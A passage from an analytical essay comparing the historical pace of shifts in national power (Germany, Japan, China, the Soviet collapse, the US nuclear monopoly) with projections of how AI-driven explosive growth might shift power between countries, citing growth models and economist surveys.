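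Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, estimates that the Soviet economy peaked at about 44 per cent of American GDP during the Cold War. She also notes that CINC has the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling further behind in technology. Few people who lived through the period would recognise the transfer of world leadership that CINC implies.

Japan's share of world GDP rose from 3.0 to 7.8 per cent between 1950 and 1973. About a third of this gain was recovery, since Japan's share had been nearly 5 per cent in 1940. Its later rise looks much steeper in United Nations figures for manufacturing, as charted by FEE, an American free-market foundation. In these figures, Japan passed the Soviet Union in 1983, and by 1993 it had 22.1 per cent of world manufacturing against America's 22.9.

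Bairoch had put Japan at only 9.1 per cent in 1980. Joining the two series would show a gain of a full percentage point a year for 13 years, but much of that gain would come from exchange rates. The United Nations figures value output in current dollars, and the yen more than doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1993. A Japanese factory that made the same number of cars in both years would have doubled its share of the world's output in the United Nations figures.

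### China since 1978

China's rise is the largest since America's. Lind puts its growth at about 10 per cent a year from the start of economic reform in 1979 until 2018, which doubled the economy every eight years. Maddison thought the official figures were too high, but by his estimates China's share of world GDP still tripled in 25 years.

The timing differs at market exchange rates. *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers* (Beckley, 2025) reports that China's GDP rose from 12 per cent of America's in 2000 to 41 per cent in 2010 and 70 per cent by 2020, a gain of 29 percentage points in each decade. China's share of world GDP at market rates rose more slowly, from under 4 per cent in 2000 to about 9 per cent in 2010 and 17 per cent in 2020, or roughly 0.5 points a year in the first decade and 0.8 in the second.

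Beckley, who measures GDP in dollars at market exchange rates, finds that China's fell from 70 to 64 per cent of America's between 2020 and 2024. Lind, who uses purchasing power, puts it at 130 per cent in 2023. China's output of goods and services grew faster than America's over those four years. The dollar ratio fell because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices barely moved, and because the yuan weakened. Beckley prefers the dollar measure because it reflects a country's ability to buy things abroad, but it is a poor guide to how many ships China can build with Chinese steel and labour.

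China produced about 12 per cent of world manufacturing output in 2007, and Beckley says it now produces a third of the world's goods. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are comparable, China's share rose by a little over one percentage point a year for 18 years, faster than any rise in the table.

### Germany then and China now

Mandle compares China's rise with Germany's. A theory that world leadership changes hands in cycles of about a century led him to expect that the two leaders, Britain and the United States, would decline at similar rates and that the two challengers would rise at similar rates. He found support for the prediction about the challengers but not for the one about the leaders.

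The rates in brackets below come from his levels, because of the decimal error in his printed rates.

| Measure | Germany, 1885–1914 | China, since 2000 | Britain, 1885–1914 | United States, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 11.4 to 15.8 (+0.15) | 15.4 to 23.1 (+0.55) | 21.6 to 13.8 (−0.27) | 15.3 to 13.3 (−0.14) |
| Naval tonnage | 5.7 to 13.7 (+0.28) | 4.8 to 9.5 (+0.24) | 29.9 to 31.8 (+0.07) | 44.6 to 40.8 (−0.38) |
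| MMP | 5.7 to 12.6 (+0.24) | 5.5 to 7.6 (+0.10) | 18.4 to 20.0 (+0.06) | 21.3 to 19.6 (−0.08) |

(The CINC figures for China and the United States cover 2002 to 2016. Tonnage runs from 2000 to 2020 for China and from 2010 to 2020 for the United States, and MMP runs to 2022 for both.)

Mandle writes in his summary that China has gained faster than Germany did on all measures, but the levels he reports contradict this. China has gained more than three times as fast on CINC, but Germany gained more than twice as fast on MMP and slightly faster in tonnage. Germany turned a modest industrial rise into a rapid military one, whereas China has so far come closer to the reverse, with a rapid industrial rise and a slower military one.

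Part of the difference arises because, as Mandle points out, fewer sovereign states had armed forces to count before 1914, so a given amount of building added more to a country's share of the total. The Chinese tonnage figures also predate the navy's third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, which displaces at least 80,000 tons. Including it would close little of the gap in MMP rates, though, because tonnage makes up only a quarter of that index.

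Britain's row shows that a country can decline economically without declining militarily. Britain lost more than a third of its CINC share in 29 years, while its shares of naval tonnage and military power rose slightly. Parliament had decided in 1889 to keep the fleet larger than the next two combined, and Britain could still afford it.

### The fastest peacetime decades

Bairoch and Maddison give figures only for certain years, so the fastest periods of change we can identify are often a little longer than a decade.

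America's share of world manufacturing rose by 0.65 percentage points a year from 1900 to 1913, the fastest rise in manufacturing before 1938 and about twice the median for the manufacturing cases in the first table. The fastest rise in share of world GDP at purchasing power parity was China's, from 7.8 per cent in 1990 to 15.1 per cent in 2003. It averaged 0.56 points a year, between two and three times the median for GDP. China's rise from 2002 to 2016 was also the fastest of the CINC cases, at about four times the rate of Germany or the United States before 1914.

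A few other possible cases would be faster than these. The United States lost about 0.8 percentage points of world manufacturing a year between 1928 and 1938, when its share fell from 39.3 to 31.4 per cent. The Depression caused this fall, and the lost share was spread among many countries. China has recently gained about one point of world manufacturing a year, and the Soviet figure, which is doubtful, is 1.4. Even on a generous reading of the evidence, then, the fastest peacetime rises were between 1 and 1.5 points a year, five to seven times the usual pace.

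GDP at market exchange rates shows even bigger swings, but they are poor evidence of shifts in power. According to Beckley, Russia's economy quadrupled relative to America's between 2000 and 2010, then lost about a third of its relative size over the next decade. Changes in oil prices and the value of the rouble caused most of these swings. Russia did not become four times as strong in the first decade, and its army had not shrunk by a third by the time it invaded Ukraine.

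### Why the pace was slow

A country's gain in share is its existing share multiplied by its growth advantage, and for most of these countries at least one of the two was small. China had about 5 per cent of world output in 1978, so growing seven percentage points faster than the world would have raised its share by only a third of a point in the first year. By the time a country has a large share, it has usually used up the easiest opportunities for fast growth.

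Rising powers outgrew the leading power by similar margins in each case. Bairoch's shares imply that between 1880 and 1913 German manufacturing grew 3.3 percentage points a year faster than British, and American manufacturing 3.9 points faster. Japan's GDP grew about five points a year faster than America's from 1950 to 1973, and so did China's from 1978 to 2003, on Maddison's estimates. The Soviet economy grew 5.5 points a year faster than the American economy in the 1930s, when the American economy was not growing.

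The gaps were never much larger partly because output depends on people, and populations rarely grow by more than 2 or 3 per cent a year. Germany overtook Britain in manufacturing largely because its population was about 50 per cent larger. Germany was still well behind per head in 1913, at 85 to Britain's 115 on Bairoch's index of industrialisation, reproduced by Macmillan, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

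Output per head also rose slowly. On the same index, Britain's fastest growth was 3.1 per cent a year, from 1830 to 1860. Germany reached 3.8 per cent and the United States 4.6 per cent between 1900 and 1913. They grew faster than Britain had because they could copy British machinery, but they still had to build railways, mines and steelworks before they could use it.

Capital takes time to build, even for a government willing to cut its people's consumption deeply. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output, it invests 30 per cent of its output every year, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Its capital grows by only 5 per cent a year. Raising investment to an extraordinary 45 per cent of output would double this growth to 10 per cent, but would require a large cut in consumption.

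Institutions may change even more slowly. Before a country could industrialise on a large scale, it generally needed a government that controlled its whole territory. Beckley describes three routes to this kind of rise: an industrial region conquering the rest of the country, as Prussia did in Germany; dictatorship, as under Stalin; and growth under a stronger power's protection, which he thinks China enjoyed from the 1970s. Schooling also limits how fast a country can rise. Beckley reports that in 2020 nearly a quarter of working-age Indians had never attended school, and those adults would remain in the workforce for decades even if India immediately built all the classrooms it needs.

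### Is the age of rising powers over?

Beckley argues in an October 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article that no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the global balance of power. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), he defines a rising power as one whose economy and military are growing much faster than the world average. He thinks such powers have existed only since the Industrial Revolution, which allowed productivity, population and armies to grow together. Five new great powers appeared between 1850 and 1949, and only China has appeared since.

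His reasons are that productivity growth has slowed, populations are ageing and conquest has become harder. The population figures are the strongest part of the argument, because most workers of the next two decades have already been born. He expects China to lose about 240 million working-age adults over 25 years, or 24.5 per cent, while the United States gains 3.7 per cent. Output per worker would have to grow about 1.3 percentage points a year faster in China than in the United States for the two economies to keep their present relative sizes.

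The overtaking formula also supports him on India, the only other candidate. In 2025 the American economy was nearly eight times the size of India's at market exchange rates. If India grew four percentage points a year faster than America, it would take about 50 years to catch up.

GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* objects that books and articles had been announcing China's peak every few years for decades, and had all been wrong so far. That record is a good reason to be wary of confident dates, but it doesn't answer the demographic argument, which was much weaker when China's workforce was still growing.

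China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* focuses more on what governments should do about such forecasts. It accepts that cooperation among America's partners in Asia has made China less likely to get its way in the region, but argues that this does not justify basing policy on Chinese decline.

Lind's evidence poses a bigger problem, because it suggests that overtaking is the wrong test. For each decade from 1820 to 1990, she compared the capabilities of the countries that historians and political scientists largely agree were great powers with those of the leading state. The median great power had only 27 per cent of the leader's GDP. On Beckley's own measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, the median was 15 per cent of the leader's level, while China is now at 36 per cent of the United States' level. China could therefore stop gaining on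 the United States and still be a stronger challenger than most great powers have been.

The two are partly answering different questions. Beckley may well be right that no country will replace the United States at the top by ordinary growth in the next few decades. The balance could still face a serious challenge, and Beckley thinks so too. He regards China as a massive threat, partly because its growth is slowing.

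His least secure premise is about technology. A Stimson Center podcast panel on the article asked whether the era of transformative discoveries had ended. Beckley mentions forecasts that AI could make world output grow by 30 per cent a year, but sides with the majority of economists, who expect it to add about one percentage point to growth. He argues that the worst labour shortages are in physical and social work, such as nursing and cooking, and that economies may need decades to reorganise around new tools. If machines could do that work too, a shrinking workforce would no longer hold a country back in the way his population figures imply.

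## The fastest shifts on record: wars, collapses and new weapons

The fastest peacetime rises seem to have reached only 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Wars and political collapses have sometimes shifted power much faster.

| Case | Share of what | Change | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German unification | World GDP | about 3% to 6.5% | 1866–71 | +0.7 |
| German rearmament | Military spending of seven powers | 14% to 39% | 1933–38 | +4.8 |
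| Fall of France | World manufacturing | 4.4% to almost nothing | May–June 1940 | −37 (annualised) |
| American mobilisation | Arms production of six powers | 8% to 46% | 1940–43 | +13 |
| American mobilisation | World warship tonnage | about 30% to 61% | 1940–45 | about +6 |
| Soviet collapse | World GDP | about 7.5% to 3.3% | 1989–92 | −1.4 |

The GDP figures are based on Maddison's estimates and the manufacturing figure on Bairoch's. The figures for military spending and arms production come from tables in Kennedy's 1987 book. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the same gain is a larger share of the total for six or seven countries than of the world total.

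### Conquest

Prussia had about 19 million people when it went to war with Austria in the summer of 1866. It won in seven weeks, annexed Hanover and several smaller states, and became the leader of a North German Confederation of 30 million. The southern German states joined during the war with France, and by 1871 the new empire had 41 million people.

If output was roughly proportional to population, the government in Berlin more than doubled its share of world GDP in five years. That share grew 14 times as fast as Germany's did over the next four decades, and almost none of the increase came from economic growth. Bairoch's manufacturing figures don't show the effect of unification, because he counts the German states as one economy from the start.

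On a world scale, 0.7 points a year is slower than China's recent rise, because Prussia was small to begin with. The shift was much larger relative to France. Prussia had half as many people as France in 1866, and five years later Germany had about 14 per cent more than France.

The fall of France was much faster. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and France signed an armistice on 22 June, so a country with 4.4 per cent of the world's manufacturing before the war lost its independence in 43 days. That works out to 37 percentage points a year, but the annualised rate means little because France had only 4.4 points to lose.

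Germany gained less than France lost. Economic historians estimate that occupation payments took more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942, and over half in 1943, but by then output had fallen a long way. No index of national power would have predicted the defeat, because France and its allies had about as many divisions as Germany, and more tanks.

### Mobilisation

Germany's rearmament shows how far military power can shift while economic power hardly changes. Germany's share of military spending among the seven largest powers rose by 24 percentage points in five years, while its share of world manufacturing rose only from 11.6 per cent in 1928 to 12.7 per cent in 1938. The spending figures are shaky because Germany and the Soviet Union both fixed their exchange rates, but aircraft production also shows a rapid military build-up. German factories built 368 aircraft in 1933 and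 8,295 in 1939.

The United States did the same thing from a much larger base. It already had about 31 per cent of world manufacturing in 1938, but it made only 8 per cent of the six main powers' arms in 1940. In 1943 it made 46 per cent. This gain of 13 points a year is the fastest sustained gain in the table. The Depression helped a lot, because it had left many factories and millions of workers idle.

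The naval figures are less certain. By 1945 the United States had 61.3 per cent of the world's warship tonnage, according to the Modelski and Thompson figures that Mandle cites. Its interwar share of about 30 per cent is only a guess, based on the naval treaties of the period, which gave it that share of the battleship tonnage of the five largest navies. By 1949 the American share had reached 71.8 per cent, although the United States had mostly stopped building warships and was shrinking its navy. Its share rose because the Japanese fleet was gone and Britain was scrapping ships.

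Mobilisation is quick because it turns existing economic strength into weapons, but the size of the economy also limits how far it can go. A country cannot spend more than its whole output on arms, and in practice even a country at war needs more than half of that output for other things. Countries can also demobilise quickly. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and about 1.5 million two years later.

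### State collapse

The share of world GDP produced under Moscow's rule fell by just over four percentage points between 1989 and 1992. About three of those points went with the other 14 republics when the Soviet Union broke up, and the rest was due to the economic slump.

At 1.4 points a year, this shift was hardly faster than the quickest peacetime changes, yet few people would dispute that it transformed world politics. GDP is a poor measure of what happened. Moscow also lost half the population it governed and its alliance in Eastern Europe, which indexes of individual states leave out. It kept nearly all its nuclear weapons, which is one reason no other country tried to exploit its weakness by force.

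### Do the losers recover?

Most wars shift relative power very little. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 countries over 150 years and finds that a war of average intensity is associated with an output loss of close to 10 per cent in the country where it is fought. If that country had a tenth of world output, its share would fall by about one percentage point.

Major defeats reduce a country's power far more, but the loss may be temporary. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) studied 32 cases of countries that won, lost or stayed out of major wars. They extended each country's pre-war growth trend to estimate what its power would have been without the war, then compared this with its actual power. Winners and neutrals ended up close to their trends. Losers fell well below theirs at first but had caught up after 15 to 20 years, a pattern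 that Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor.

A country that has lost half its output must grow 3.9 percentage points a year faster than its old trend rate (ln(2)/18) to return to its old growth path in 18 years. If the old rate was 3 per cent, it must grow almost 7 per cent a year. West Germany and Japan both did something like this after 1945.

The economist Mancur Olson suggested that defeat helps losers grow so fast by sweeping away the cartels, unions and other interest groups that hold an economy back. Arbetman and Kugler tested this idea in *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective*. They found that economic destruction sped up recovery, but that the destruction of political structures added nothing to the explanation.

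A later test, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), covered the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the belligerents regained their lost population. The most developed ones also recovered economically within a generation, but less developed ones recovered only partly, and the least developed did not recover at all. The phoenix factor therefore applies mainly to rich countries, which still have their engineers after losing their factories.

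The finding also covers only economic output. West Germany was back on its growth path by about 1960, but it was half of a divided country, had foreign armies on its soil and had renounced nuclear weapons. War can change relative power permanently when it changes borders or takes away a state's freedom to arm itself, even if the economy recovers completely.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For a little over 49 months, the United States was the only country with a weapon that could destroy a city.

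This does not show up in CINC, and on conventional measures the Soviet Union was catching up. By 1949 the American economy was less than three times the size of the Soviet one, according to Paul Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, and in 1948 the Soviet Union had twice as many soldiers. Shares of the world's nuclear weapons would not show it either, because the American share was 100 per cent throughout, even as the arsenal grew enormously.

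Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts of the bombs than the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* table that Avey uses.

| Year | Bombs (Avey) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total yield in megatons (Avey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The lower series is probably better because it appeared in 1994, a year after the American energy secretary released official figures for 1946 to 1961 (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*).

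Even the lower series overstates what the United States could have used. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one. By the middle of that year all the assembly teams together could prepare only two bombs a day, so that year's 50 bombs would have taken 25 days.

Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those aircraft had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack. In 303 bombing runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to destroy them.

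#### What the United States gained from it

The bomb seems to have made the Soviet Union more careful. Avey lists several retreats. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, but dropped the idea when President Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date in March 1946, but left by May. The Soviet Union demanded a say over the Turkish Straits, then stopped pressing for it. It blockaded the Western sectors of Berlin in 1948, but accepted defeat when the Americans and British supplied the city by air.

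It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the bomb. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an American nuclear response during the Berlin crisis. They had many other reasons for caution, including the damage the Second World War had done to their country.

David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that the American nuclear monopoly gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. But the monopoly also made Stalin bargain harder, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. At a meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima, the Americans expected him to be more pliable but found him stubborn.

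The most overt example Holloway gives of the atomic bomb's use in diplomacy is Truman's decision in July 1948 to send B-29 bombers to Europe, though the aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

Despite its monopoly, the United States also failed to achieve its largest diplomatic aim. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, under which it would have given up its bombs and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology everywhere. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. He also kept control of Eastern Europe throughout the monopoly. This evidence suggests that the bomb helped to stop the Soviet Union from taking new territory but could not make it give up anything it already held.

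*Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter of a history of nuclear strategy, argues that the monopoly let the United States put off hard choices about military policy, because the country could manage threats without another effort like World War II.

#### Why it did not strike

According to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for opposing wars, and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued that the United States should threaten or launch a nuclear first strike against the Soviet Union. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, George Quester set out the case that a war in which one side had a few crude bombs and the other had none might have prevented a later war in which both had hydrogen bombs.

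The military objection was that the attack would probably have failed. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile the Red Army could have taken most of Western Europe. American estimates of how long this would take ranged from two to six months. In March 1949 the Western allies could muster only about ten divisions to resist. American planners expected to retreat, bomb the Soviet Union slowly from Britain and the Middle East, and fight their way back into Europe, much as they had in the Second World War.

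Preventive war also faced moral and political objections. The historian Gian Gentile describes how the idea spread among American planners after 1945, though its supporters were often cryptic about it because it clashed with a strong national ideal of never striking first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preventive strike, and did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

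Washington also thought it had more time, and a government that expects its advantage to last has less reason to use it at once. The Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had considered probable.

If the United States held back mainly because it was too weak to win, its restraint is a poor guide to what a state with a much greater advantage would do. But the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until 28 December 1949, so the American arsenal remained far larger for some time, and on Gartner's figures it grew by more than half in 1950. Truman still did not seriously consider using the bomb in the Korean War. This suggests that moral and political restraint played some part, though the Red Army could still have retaliated in Europe.

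### How long technological leads last

Bostrom looked at six technologies that both superpowers considered important, and estimated how long the second took to follow the first.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
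| Human space flight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

The median lag is 20 months. Bostrom concludes that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical of such races. The laggard often benefited from spying and published information, and it always knew that the goal was achievable.

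Some of these lags depend on which event is counted. Bostrom's own table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, which would make the lag about nine months. The figure of 36 months fits the Soviet test of November 1955. Holloway treats the device tested then as the Soviet Union's first true hydrogen bomb, and the 1953 device as an intermediate type. The order for intercontinental missiles also depends on the event. The Soviet Union flew one successfully in August 1957, well before the United States did, but the United States put them into service slightly earlier.

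Six cases from one rivalry are also a small and unusual sample, because both countries watched each other closely and spent whatever they needed to keep up. Other states were much slower. Britain first tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A technology can therefore reach the closest rival within four years while most countries still lack it decades later.

Secret software might be a closer parallel with AI, but the lags are harder to see. Bostrom mentions two important encryption methods that academics published in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers turned out to have known them since the early 1970s, and nobody outside had noticed.

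The value of a lead depends on the technology as well as on the lead's length. The Soviet Union's four-month lead in satellites brought it prestige but very little military strength. The United States had a 49-month lead with the fission bomb, but its arsenal was only becoming formidable as the monopoly ended.

### Which case looks most like AI

An AI-driven shift would have little in common with conquest or state collapse, at least at first. Conquest transfers existing people and factories from one government to another, whereas AI is supposed to create new capacity inside the leading country. A rival could collapse under the strain of falling behind, but the shift would have caused that collapse.

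Wartime mobilisation is a closer analogy for AI than it appears. The United States could arm quickly in 1940 because it already had the factories and workers. Bostrom describes a similar possibility called hardware overhang, in which there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies by the time somebody writes software as capable as a person. A government could then move those copies from civilian work to military research much faster than Detroit's carmakers could switch to bombers. Mobilisation levels off once the spare capacity runs out, but in the more dramatic AI scenarios growth continues because the machines help to build more machines.

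The nuclear monopoly is the case whose cause most resembles that of an AI-driven shift. One country's research project produced a new kind of power that the indices of national power didn't measure, and its rivals had to guess how far behind they were. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

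But the bomb did not make the American economy grow faster or help American scientists stay ahead of Soviet ones. AI might do both, so a lead in AI could widen instead of closing after four years. The lead could also become usable sooner. The American arsenal took four years to grow from two bombs to 170 because plutonium was scarce, whereas a finished AI program can run on every suitable chip its owner has.

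Two other differences make domination harder today than in 1945. No rival had nuclear weapons then, but the main ones do now, which limits what any leader could force them to accept. Everybody also knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, whereas a state using AI to analyse intelligence might gain an advantage its rivals could not see, so they would have no reason to give way.

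## Projected shifts through faster economic growth

Faster growth from AI would change the division of world output only if some countries gained more from it than others. Projecting a shift therefore requires estimating both how much AI speeds up growth and how unequally countries benefit. Economists have studied the effect on growth far more than how the benefits differ between countries.

### Growth when machines can do the work

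If economies could spend output on machine labour, which would then produce more output, the supply of workers would no longer limit investment. A firm that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output, because nobody is free to run the extra machines. If it could also double its workforce by buying machine labour, its output would double.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on this loop. They defined explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak in a year, about ten times the usual pace. Even with no new inventions, they calculated, growth would pass that mark if

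cost of a machine worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that a country invests, and the machine worker does as much as an average American one. From the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they arrived at a cost of about $15,000. A country would then need to invest only 20 per cent of its output, which Western countries have often done.

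The result depends heavily on that cost. At $30,000 the country would have to invest 32 per cent of its output, and at $150,000 it would have to invest all of its output. The cost estimate covers only computing and electricity, so a machine that can lay bricks would cost more.

This loop produces fast growth at a steady percentage rate. Growth becomes superexponential if technology improves as well, because doubling the inputs then more than doubles output. Working against this, new ideas get harder to find. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if

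a + b > 1

where a is the percentage rise in output when the inputs that money can buy rise by 1 per cent, and b is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. They take b to be 0.32 for the American economy, so a has to exceed 0.68. If machines did everything, a would be about 1. If people still did a third of the work by value, it would be about 0.67, and growth would just fail to accelerate.

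Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth by the end of the century was about as likely as not. Their main doubts were about regulation, the pace of automation, and inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy.

### When AI does the research

AI could create feedback in economic growth by automating production and by automating research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, treats automated production as a separate case. Feedback from automated research could be faster because better software doesn't need new factories.

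*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how this changes a standard growth equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth of A slows as A rises. If AI does the research, labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, or C × A, and the equation becomes

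yearly improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Progress now accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, even without more chips. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 7 per cent when β is 0.5, and lowers it by about 7 per cent when β is 0.7. A small difference in β, which measures how fast ideas run out, can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

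*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It measures AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to keep accelerating, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The paper roughly estimates that the productivity gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

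Even if AI research accelerated sharply, GDP growth might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy pays for. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI could become very good at finding algorithms without becoming much better at running a hospital. The acceleration could also end early, because if part of a system already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

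*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both loops together. In its simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. A singularity is the date at which output becomes infinite in the model. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth keeps accelerating until it hits a limit that the model leaves out.

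### A model that ran too hot

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which investment in computing expands the range of tasks AI can do, which raises output, which in turn pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in the model may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them.

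In Potlogea and Ho's default run, the world economy grew by 23 per cent in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. They added three kinds of friction: AI companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

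The model's estimate of the best level of AI investment for 2025, $25 trillion, is harder to believe. That is about a quarter of world output and 50 times the planned cost of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which was to be spread over several years. Either investors missed an extraordinary opportunity or the model leaves out something they knew about, and it does leave out robotics and the time that businesses need to adopt a technology.

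A commenter on the post *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE has, in effect, only one consumer good. In a real economy people want haircuts as well as software, and when software becomes almost free they spend more of their income on haircuts. The sectors that improve least come to dominate spending and slow overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect.

Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work in fixed proportions, each done by half the workforce, and AI takes over one kind completely at no cost. The displaced workers move to the other kind, output doubles, and then growth returns to normal. If the doubling took 20 years, it would add only about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. If AI took over nine-tenths of the work instead, output would rise tenfold.

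What happens to the last tenth therefore matters a great deal, but slow progress there may not rule out explosive growth. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (*Data-Driven Automation*, 2026) find that automation always becomes slow in the long run, even when it is heading towards completion. Growth in their model still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, though wages stagnate.

### The case for a modest effect

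Agrawal, McHale and Oettl note that economists are far from a consensus on AI and growth. Two leading growth economists, Daron Acemoglu and Chad Jones, disagree widely. Acemoglu adds up the savings from AI. If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on 5 per cent of all work, the economy gains about 0.75 per cent. In his model, extra output doesn't buy more workers who then raise output again, because AI helps with some tasks and people still do the rest. He made his estimate in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, so it probably understates the share of work affected.

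Other experts expect a little more growth than Acemoglu does. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, while long-run official and private forecasts are typically 1.7 per cent.

The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI is as good as highly competent chief executives and robots can work in any home. According to a summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave this a 14 per cent chance, and the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent even if it happened. So these economists and the growth modellers disagree mainly about what very good AI would do to an economy, and less about how good it will become.

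*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the American president's Council of Economic Advisers, collects both low and high estimates. It asks whether AI could repeat the Great Divergence of the nineteenth century, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The paper gives no projected shares of world output, so the table shows shares calculated from the top of each estimate's range. The calculation assumes, very generously, that the United States starts with 25 per cent of world output and gets the whole gain while no other country gets any.

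| Estimate | Gain in GDP | American share afterwards | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.6% in 10 years | 25.3% | 0.03 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in 10 years | 26.3% | 0.13 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 15% in 10 years | 27.7% | 0.27 |
| Aldasoro and others | 45% in 10 years | 32.6% | 0.76 |
| Economists surveyed, rapid progress | 25% by 2050 | 29.4% | 0.18 |

Only the estimate by Aldasoro and others implies a shift that would be fast by historical standards. The Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers figures cover the whole world, so they don't by themselves imply any change in America's share.

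AI investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and the Council of Economic Advisers thinks this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. The investment figure does not rule them out, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anybody later finds a profitable use for it. Acemoglu was estimating what AI would add to production once businesses used it.

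The comparison with the nineteenth century is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the Great Divergence, though enormous, took generations. Britain's share of world GDP rose by only 0.08 percentage points a year between 1820 and 1870. The Great Divergence also mainly separated industrial countries from agrarian ones, so a divergence between the United States and China, which both have advanced AI industries, would need a different explanation. The council explicitly leaves out AGI, which it thinks would make growth "absolutely explosive".

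### Why a lead might widen

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought starts where the council stops, with AI that can do all cognitive and physical work. He represents superexponential growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

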